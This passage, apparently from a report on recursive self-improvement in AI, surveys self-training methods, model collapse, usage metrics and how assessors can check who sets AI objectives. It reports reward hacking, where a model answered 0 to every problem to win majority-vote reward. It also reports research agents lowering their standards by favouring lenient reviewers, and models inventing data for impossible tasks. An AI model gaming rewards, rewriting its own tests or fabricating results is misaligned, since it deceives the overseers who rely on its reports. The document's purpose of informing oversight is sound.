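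SEAL comes closest to a model that controls its own training, but people still made most of the important decisions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that both studies allow only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Zweiger and colleagues, who developed SEAL, also supplied the test questions for every passage. They suggest that a model might write its own questions and decide when to update its weights, but they tried neither. SEAL also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as the self-edits accumulated.

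Later systems have mostly applied the propose-and-solve method to new kinds of task, and they still need a good way to check the results. *Agent0* (2025) applies the method to agents that use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information, and uses an external search environment to ground the questions and answers. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (September 2026) does not train the model that writes the tasks, but it still gets its labels by pooling the Solver's answers, so it keeps R-Zero's main weakness. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the loop, which raises the question of systems that change their own evaluators. According to Chen and colleagues, the method works best where a program can check the results, such as in formal theorem proving.

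### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on the output of earlier models causes irreversible defects in later ones. Rare things disappear first. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain bird, a sample of 5,000 sentences has about a 61% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained on that sample can't learn about the bird, and neither can any model trained on its output.

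*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a simple mathematical case in which each generation fits a bell curve to a sample from the generation before. The curve gets narrower until all its values are the same. With samples of 100, the most obvious estimate of the variance (the average squared distance from the sample's mean) is 1% too low on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Correcting the estimate removes this steady shrinkage, but random errors still accumulate. This fits the finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

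In the bell-curve case, each generation learns only from the one before it. But developers can keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this and found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data were added to the real data instead of replacing them.

Later work has mostly supported this reply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a result in which collapse persists with mixed data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it.

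Some of this disagreement is about words. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* warns that researchers use "model collapse" in several senses. A model may stop getting worse from one generation to the next and still be worse than it would have been without the synthetic data. Such a model has avoided collapse if the term means continuing decline, but not if it means any loss of quality caused by synthetic data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reserves the term "total collapse" for a model that has lost all information about the original data, a far more extreme outcome than a drop in quality.

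For RSI, it matters more that a system can avoid collapse without improving. The basic collapse experiments train each model on whatever the previous one produced, so at best they preserve what the original data contained. STaR checks answers against an answer key and Absolute Zero checks them by running Python, so each rejected mistake adds information from outside the model. The collapse results therefore apply less directly to them than to R-Zero, whose labels come from the model itself.

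A reliable filter does not give complete protection either. Chen and colleagues report a study of models learning to write code, in which the evaluator could verify the answers. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, in some cases to nearly zero. A filter can remove wrong answers, but it can't restore a kind of answer that the model has stopped giving. Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop with no outside information will degrade, but that no practical system has to be closed in this way. Nobody has yet established how little outside information is enough to prevent the decline.

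### Whether self-generated data can serve as a threshold

"The model trains on data that it wrote" would be a poor threshold because it would have been crossed years too early. GPT-J met that condition in 2022, and the practice is now routine.

Requiring a high percentage of self-generated data would not help much to identify a system that improves itself. A few thousand well-chosen problems can improve a model's successor more than millions of easy ones that teach it almost nothing. The data might also come from another company's model, as in the SEAL comparison that used data generated by GPT-4.1. Such data are synthetic, but the model trained on them has not improved itself. A low percentage does not rule out self-improvement either, because AI could be redesigning the training method while people write all the examples.

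Stricter versions of the condition would be informative. One would require the model to select its training data without help, and to do so better than a rule that people wrote. An assessor would first have to find out who set the system's selection rule, because a system can look autonomous when it isn't. R-Zero needs no human labels, but people decided that it should keep the questions with three to seven matching answers. The assessor could then give the model and the human rule the same pool of examples, train identical copies on what each selects, and compare the copies on problems that neither has seen. If the copy trained on the model's selection does better, the model has contributed more than extra data.

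A second condition is that the gains continue over repeated rounds. This is closer to the definition of RSI, which requires the improved model to contribute more the next time. The developer would need to report the gain from each round separately, because a total doesn't show whether nearly all of the gain came in the first round, as it did with R-Zero. It would also have to keep the amount of training the same in each round. STaR's design is partly suitable because each round started again from the original weights, which helps isolate the effect of the new data. But Zelikman and colleagues also increased the number of training steps by 20% each round, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the extra training.

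Even steady gains could mean that training is drawing out abilities the model already had. An assessor can test this by giving the original model many attempts at problems its successor now solves on the first try. If the original sometimes succeeds, training has made an existing ability more dependable, and that kind of gain will run out sooner than gains from new abilities. The assessor can also train a control copy with random rewards, which Huang and colleagues list among the signals researchers have used to improve reasoning. Any gain the control shares did not come from the quality of the self-generated data.

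The most significant result would be a gain in work that no program can check, such as choosing a research question. Absolute Zero's improvement in mathematics shows that practice in one field can help in another, but a program can mark the answers in both fields. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue. An assessor could look for such a gain by having experts compare the old and new models' work on tasks not used in training, without knowing which model produced which. The experts would be slow and would sometimes disagree, but if they consistently preferred the new model's work, either the skill would have carried over from checkable tasks or the model's judgement would have become good enough to filter its own output. In the second case, developers could extend the method to much of the research that people still direct.

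## Checking who sets the objectives and judges the results

A model can write and filter all of its own training data and still work towards a goal that people chose. Absolute Zero's model invented every practice task, but the researchers had designed the reward and chosen the benchmarks. To find out how much of the process AI controls, an assessor has to ask where the objectives came from. "Objective" can refer to four layers:

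- The reward in a training run is the score that the training program uses to adjust the weights. Engineers usually choose its source, such as a test suite or a judge model, which then produces the individual scores.
- The practice tasks determine what the model gets better at. People used to write most of them, but models now write many.
- The test of success decides whether a new model or method is better than the old one, and so whether the developer keeps it. In nearly all published work, people choose this test before the system starts.
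- The research agenda is the choice of which problems to work on and which to abandon. As far as companies have disclosed, people still set it.

At every layer, someone or something writes a rule, and someone or something applies it. A judge model that uses an engineer's rubric to grade a million answers produces every score but doesn't set the objective. It does set an objective if it rewrites the rubric, even if it never grades an answer.

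### Why a system that rewrites its own test is different

Suppose a model gets 40% of difficult proofs right and 90% of short exercises. A test that weights the two equally gives it a score of 65. If the model can edit the test and reduces the weight of the proofs to 10% of the total, its score rises to 85, although it is no better at mathematics.

With a fixed test, people outside the system can compare an old model and a new one on the same problems. Once the system changes the test as well, a higher score could mean a better model, an easier test or both. The new test also helps to select the next model, which may write the test after that, so one bad judgement can affect every later round. Changing the test is therefore a change in kind, because it alters what "better" means and the system's own scores can no longer show whether it has improved.

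An assessor can partly fix the comparison by scoring both models on both tests. If the new model wins only on the test it wrote, no independent evidence supports the claim that it is better. The old test may still be the worse of the two, because benchmarks become less informative as models learn their peculiarities. When the tests give conflicting results, the assessor needs a third test that neither model influenced.

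Even when people write the rule, a system can satisfy it in a way they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from training by majority vote, the method R-Zero uses to label answers. A model with 3 billion weights attempted each science problem several times and earned a reward when its final answer matched the most common one. By step 846 of training, it was answering 0 to every problem. In one attempt, it correctly calculated a mass of sugar as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

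In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward a model assigned itself jumped just as its accuracy on separate test problems collapsed. A developer who watched only the reward would think the training had succeeded. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on correct answers, using problems from a mathematics competition. The model's answers came to agree with each other much faster when it trained on the votes, but its accuracy did not rise to match.

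A self-judging system can also fail without exploiting a loophole, because the same weights produce the answer and the judgement. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers. If a wrong answer starts ahead, training can make the right one so rare that it stops appearing, and voting can no longer recover it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard that watches for this disappearance and intervenes before the wrong majority takes hold. The survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

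Self-judgement does work in some conditions. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds and Lopez (2025) had a model write practice problems, solve them and judge its own solutions, and it improved by 8% over the starting model. They used number puzzles and integrals, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a more general explanation of when votes can replace verification, based on whether the errors across a batch of problems have something in common. Unrelated errors should largely cancel when the training program averages over the batch, whereas a shared error, such as a habit of answering 0, pushes the weights the same way every time. An assessor therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes a self-judging system makes as well as how many.

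### What people fixed in the main experiments

The idea of a model that gets better at judging itself goes back several years. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's Llama 2 70B. For each request, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the new model. After two rounds, it won 20.44% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 9.94%. Its judgement also improved, with its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rising from 78.7% to 81.7%.

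People set the standard, and it never changed. The researchers wrote the scoring instructions, which covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before the self-training began, they also trained the model on 1,630 example judgements that matched human rankings, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training then added only three points, compared with more than thirteen from the human data. The wording of the instructions mattered more than either, since a different five-point scale gave only 26.6% agreement, compared with 65.1% for theirs.

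The gain in answer quality is also less certain than it looks. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The average answer more than doubled in length. In a small blind comparison, Yuan and colleagues judged answers themselves and broadly agreed with GPT-4, but they left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that edits its own program. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system tests each change instead of proving anything. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a Claude model and the code that gives the model its tools, and then repeats four steps:

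1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 repetitions, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. In a control run, the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, and the gains soon levelled off. This is some evidence that the agents that scored higher were also better at making improvements, which recursion requires.

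The system could not change its benchmarks, its rule for picking agents or the weights of the model. Even a fixed test can overstate the improvement of a system that uses it to choose among candidates. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the gain was almost a third smaller, at 16.5 points. Some of the improvement did carry over between benchmarks, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that if the benchmarks leave out safety, such a system could become less safe over successive generations while its scores rise.

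*Hyperagents* (2026) extends this design by letting the system rewrite the procedure that produces its changes. The system can revise its improvement process this way without choosing its own test of success.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, comes closer to the point where a system changes its own test. It automated the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents started from the same training program. One ran it unchanged to measure random variation, while the others tried different changes to the data or the training settings. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search policy, the instructions for the next round.

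The agents could consult an internal score and the public leaderboard of a contest in logical puzzles:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | The engineers' own training program |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Better training settings raised both scores |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Gains accumulated, but small ones became hard to tell from noise |
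| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | The agents learned to raise the internal score, especially on equation puzzles |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | The agents accepted a lower internal score to do better on the leaderboard |

The final model came eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues are more interested in what happened after round 3, when the agent that wrote the search policy stopped directing the search toward higher internal scores and directed it toward changes that would improve the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal one. They call this a discovery because the system changed what it used as evidence.

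That is a useful ability, but people had prepared for it by giving the agent permanent instructions that it could read but not edit. The instructions were to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to treat a gap between the two as a warning. The system replaced a misleading measure of its goal but did not change the goal. The leaderboard score also guided the search in every round, so it is not a fully independent check on the result. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment. Shi and colleagues have run the same system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but they had no human result to compare with.

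*EvoTrainer* (2026) lets agents revise both the training method and the diagnostic tools they use to decide what went wrong. It matched or exceeded human-engineered methods for mathematics and programming. Assessors should look closely at such systems, because agents that choose their own diagnostics influence which failures anyone sees.

The most striking published result comes from a task in which people set the goal entirely. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient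 the starting code is, and that real training runs would not gain as much. The comparison between models still shows how good they have become at raising a score once someone has defined it.

### What happens when nobody supplies a score

Research often begins without a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers were not online, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results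 as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers. But they had difficulty deciding what would count as an answer. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and one agent stopped exploring after 5 of its planned 42 hours.

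The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. They could not change the official standard, but in practice they lowered the standard they worked to.

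These are only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less receptive to a different approach. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't fully explain the failures. But newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score.

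That last uncertainty affects how reassuring the result is. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, as researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a company could automate much of its development with agents that are poor at open-ended research. A threshold that requires AI to set the agenda would then be reached only after much of the speed-up had happened.

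### Whether people still choose the research directions

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people still choose the research directions. In its June essay, Anthropic says people are better for now at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Setting the direction can still leave much of the work to AI. In Anthropic's project on weak models supervising stronger ones, people chose the problem and Claude agents designed the experiments. The aim was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work.

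Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 points in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So a model may help a researcher who is going wrong, but it seldom improves on a good plan. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, which is far narrower than deciding what a laboratory should investigate.

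OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that its staff still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

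OpenAI's own measurements only partly support this account. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which is good evidence that people are still steering the agents. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence, because a decision takes little text. An instruction to abandon one project and double the resources of another fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines.

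RAND found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but this is weak evidence about undisclosed systems. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from ideas that AI proposed.

AI might take over part of this work before the rest. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed direction from coming up with one. One benchmark tested the first ability with 1,099 proposals from conference papers whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic. Coming up with directions is harder to test, because it includes noticing that a question has stopped being worth asking even though the scores are still improving. Chen and colleagues call the failure to notice this "frame lock-in". A system can be honest and stable, have a reliable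 evaluator and still spend all its effort on the wrong problem. Someone using criteria other than the system's own would have to notice the mistake.

### Who specifies the tasks

The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks. In Hyperdimensional, Ball asked who specifies them. He suspects that human researchers usually do, within objectives that managers and executives have set. If so, the finding is evidence of weak rather than strong recursion.

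His question is the right one, but a person's name on a task doesn't settle it. Suppose a research manager has five hours a week to review proposals for experiments. With 20 proposals, each gets fifteen minutes. If AI agents submit 300, each gets one minute. The manager approves every experiment in both cases, but in the second can do little more than look for obvious mistakes, so people can lose control of the research without anyone deciding to give it up.

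The same can happen when the manager sees fewer proposals. If an AI reads 500 ideas and recommends five, the manager chooses among the five but has no influence over the other 495. If the AI also wrote the 500 ideas, it has set most of the agenda, even though a person makes the final decision.

Some of these conditions already exist. Human review of code is a bottleneck at Anthropic, which also reports far more new ideas than it can pursue. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public website. The reviewer is a useful addition to human review but would be a poor replacement for it. This shows why an approval step alone is not enough evidence that people at Anthropic are in control, though it doesn't show that they merely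 sign off on what AI has decided.

Ball wants people to control AI development in fact and not only in name, so the objection is mainly to how an assessor would verify that control. A log that shows a person approving every experiment is consistent with both real control and empty approval. Rejections are more informative, especially if the person gave a reason and the agents then did something different, and so is evidence that people start projects that no AI suggested. Some proposals would also test whether the people in charge still understand the work.

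### Questions for an assessor and the records that answer them

An assessor can work through the four layers and then check whether human decisions had any effect:

| Question | Records to request |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the reward, and has AI changed it? | Every version of the reward code, judge instructions and rubrics, with the author of each change |
| Who chose the practice tasks? | The rule for selecting tasks, its author, and a sample of accepted and rejected tasks |
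| Did the test of success change between two models? | Both versions of the test, with the scores of both models on each |
| Does an independent test confirm the gain? | Results on problems that played no part in training or selection, and the number of times anyone consulted them |
| Where did the successful ideas come from? | Dated proposals, including the failures, with links to the changes the company kept |
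| Did people have a real choice? | The options they saw, who drew up the list, the time spent on each decision, and all rejections and revisions |
| Could the system have altered its own evaluation? | Access permissions for the tests and the logs, and a history of changes to those permissions |

The agents' own reports cannot replace these records. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which papers by AI agents matched the average human conference submission when an automated reviewer saw only the text. When reviewers also examined the code and data, the papers looked considerably worse. In another study, seven leading models received research tasks with missing data, and all of them invented data instead of saying that the task was impossible. Only some admitted this. An assessor should therefore ask for the original files and rerun at least some of the tests, using copies that the agents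 could not edit.

An assessor can check whether the system met a goal if the company wrote it down before the work began. If the first record of the goal appears after the results, people may have approved whatever the agents happened to achieve. The project's records should also show who decided to stop unsuccessful work, because a system that makes that decision controls part of the agenda even if people choose every starting question.

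## Telling widespread use from self-improvement

Companies rarely publish records that would show who sets their models' objectives, but they often publish how much people use the models. Some observers read these usage figures as signs of RSI. For example, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, then said in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that the company's charts showed AI doing more and more of the research and getting closer to full autonomy. He may be right about the direction, but usage can rise without speeding up the research, and even faster research wouldn't establish that each new model contributes more than the last.

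### What the usage figures count

The broadest measures of AI use include people and firms outside AI development. A user count measures how many people opened a product in a given period, and an adoption survey measures how many firms use AI for at least one purpose. Activity on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share software, gives a better idea of how intensively people and firms use AI. In a study of its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. According to Anthropic's June essay, GitHub recorded about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, and was recording 275 million a week by mid-2026. A bank's programmers who use Claude to update a payment system add to these figures without changing the code that will produce the next Claude.

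The share of code that AI writes inside AI companies is more relevant, because some of that code trains models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report shares of 75% or more, with Google at 75%. Anthropic reported in its share prospectus, filed in October 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Its figure for May was more than 80% of merged code.

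The whole rise could come from a change in what Anthropic counted. In June, its leaders already put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covered only lines merged for production. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of edits. Anthropic also does not say how much of the code reaches production without human corrections. It acknowledges that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures, and it has a commercial interest in these figures because they advertise a product it sells.

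Code volume per engineer has grown by larger multiples, but it is a less informative measure. Anthropic's average for July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The typical engineer had reached 8 times the 2024 level one quarter earlier. Over roughly the same period, the company's staff grew from 940 to 5,300. If the number of engineers grew in proportion, Anthropic's total code output rose about 250-fold, but METR estimated that its models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

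Counts of agents have a similar weakness. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In an internal study published in October, Anthropic measured hours instead and found that agents' combined working hours passed those of the staff in March. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. Adding agents may therefore only add sessions that wait for the same people.

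The prospectus also values internal use at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. By this measure, the monthly value of the company's own use of Claude first exceeded its personnel costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value kept rising, and in September it was more than 250 times its January level, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. This value measures how much the company consumed. It includes use by the sales and operations teams, and it would rise if employees switched to a more expensive model for the same work.

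### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a more serious attempt to measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic introduced it as a prototype in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The underlying scale comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. Its tasks for computer researchers are too vague to track AI research, since nearly everything an AI engineer does involves "computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty specific tasks at a frontier AI company, such as watching training runs for problems and keeping large groups of chips working. Each task gets a rating for how far current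 AI automates it:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, ideas or polishing text | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and put the parts together |
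| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work by examining Slack messages and other internal records. In August 2026, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so people were still closely directing most of the work.

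An AI system can "lead" a task without choosing what to investigate. If a researcher thinks of an experiment and asks for it in two sentences, and Claude writes the code, runs it and reports the result, Claude has led the task. Even level 5 has two meanings. Epoch AI's wording requires only that the system complete a task with little or no human involvement. As Mint describes Anthropic's version, the system would also have to identify the problem and decide what work it required. A company could reach level 5 under Epoch AI's wording while people still supplied every problem.

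The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate its work, so part of the rise since February could reflect more generous rating if the model or its instructions changed over that period. An assessor can check this by having the same model rerate the records from both months, and by asking people to rate a sample without knowing the records' dates. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measures like this one.

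The 26% figure also depends on how the index weights tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 74 that each take eight hours. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the working time. A fixed list of tasks may also become outdated. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarise results, which human researchers need but AI systems might not. If AI progress came to depend on methods unlike human research, a list of human tasks could miss it altogether.

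### Why a large share need not mean a large speed-up

Suppose a project takes one year without AI, and AI makes a share *p* of that year's work *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of a year, and the affected part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole project is therefore faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives the following speed-ups:

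| Share of the time affected (*p*) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 10 |

When *p* is 0.3, a tenfold speed-up on the affected work makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would barely improve on that, because the remaining human work already takes up 96% of the shortened project. When *p* is 0.8, the same tenfold speed-up makes the project about 3.6 times as fast.

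Here *p* must be a share of the time the work took before AI, but most published figures are shares of something else. If writing code used to take 30% of an engineer's time, and Claude now writes 90% of the code ten times as fast, then *p* is 0.27 (90% of 30%). The engineer's work as a whole becomes about 1.3 times as fast, even though the company can accurately report that AI writes 90% of its code.

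AI also creates work that the formula leaves out. At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. For some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions would take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the October study. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times as fast but checking its output adds 15% of the original time, the overall speed-up falls from 3.6 times to 2.3 times.

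The formula can also underestimate how much AI helps, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were probably less valuable to the company than four years of an engineer's time. But they still had some value, which a comparison limited to the projects people did before AI would miss. If researchers move to projects that need enormous amounts of routine programming, AI could help them more than the formula predicts.

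Studies of programmers show that the measured gain from AI depends heavily on which output is counted. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues linked AI to 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The formula gives roughly the same 30% if AI makes a quarter of the work ten times as fast. The gap could also have other causes, such as developers splitting their work into smaller changes or managers keeping to their old release schedules. Whatever the cause, a company that reported only its coding activity would appear to have gained far more than one that reported its releases, and neither figure would show whether an AI model had improved.

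*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures AI's help by how much faster a company's employees would have to work to be equally useful. It warns that a fivefold acceleration in labour need not make AI research progress five times as fast, because research needs more than labour. For example, a researcher who designs experiments five times as fast may just wait longer for the chips to run them on.

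Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers reported in the spring, and cites an estimate of 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Todd calculates that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Even a fourfold gain, he adds, would less than double the rate of progress by Anthropic's own estimate. Both speed-ups fit a rule in which progress grows as labour productivity to the power of 0.39, since 1.6 to that power is about 1.2 and 4 to that power is about 1.7. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, some employees were reporting by October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, whereas METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9.

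### How use could feed improvement

Use can still help improve models. Developers can train on what users write, spend the revenue on computing power, or use a model to help develop its successor. Anyone who cites a usage figure as evidence of RSI should be able to show that at least one of these is happening.

Widespread use can help improve a model when its developer keeps conversations and selects some for training. Users reveal which requests the model handles badly, and programmers who correct its code provide examples of how to do better. A developer can also learn from conversations without training on them. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, using a method meant to protect their privacy, and engineers could use a study like that to decide which skills to work on next.

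To show that use improves a successor model, a developer would have to document which user data went into a training run. It could then train two copies of the model, replacing the user data in one with the same amount of other data, and compare them on new tasks. If the copy trained on user data did better, that would show that use had improved the successor, but the useful information might have come from the users. If people wrote the corrections, the developer has found a cheap source of human teaching. AI has contributed to the improvement only if it did something that helped, such as picking out informative conversations better than a simple rule would.

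A better model can attract customers whose payments help train the next one. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is hard to game, and notes that more revenue means more money for computing power. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. This cycle of sales and training can continue for years without AI doing any of the research, as it can for any company that reinvests its revenue in better equipment.

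Widespread use also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments, and Todd reports that the price of computing power rose by 30% in four months after years of decline. The money for extra chips may not come from revenue. Infobae, citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, despite an operating profit in the second quarter. An assessor would want to see how much additional computing power went to research, who financed it, and how much it improved the resulting models.

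Internal deployment is most directly connected to RSI, because the model works on its successor. Anthropic says in its prospectus that successive versions of Claude help to run experiments, produce and process training data, and write and review code. It credits this work with advances that let it train and run models with less computing power, and says it believes internal use is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". The claim is plausible, but growth in internal use does not establish it, because Anthropic's salespeople and lawyers use Claude too. An assessor first has to separate out the use that goes into building models.

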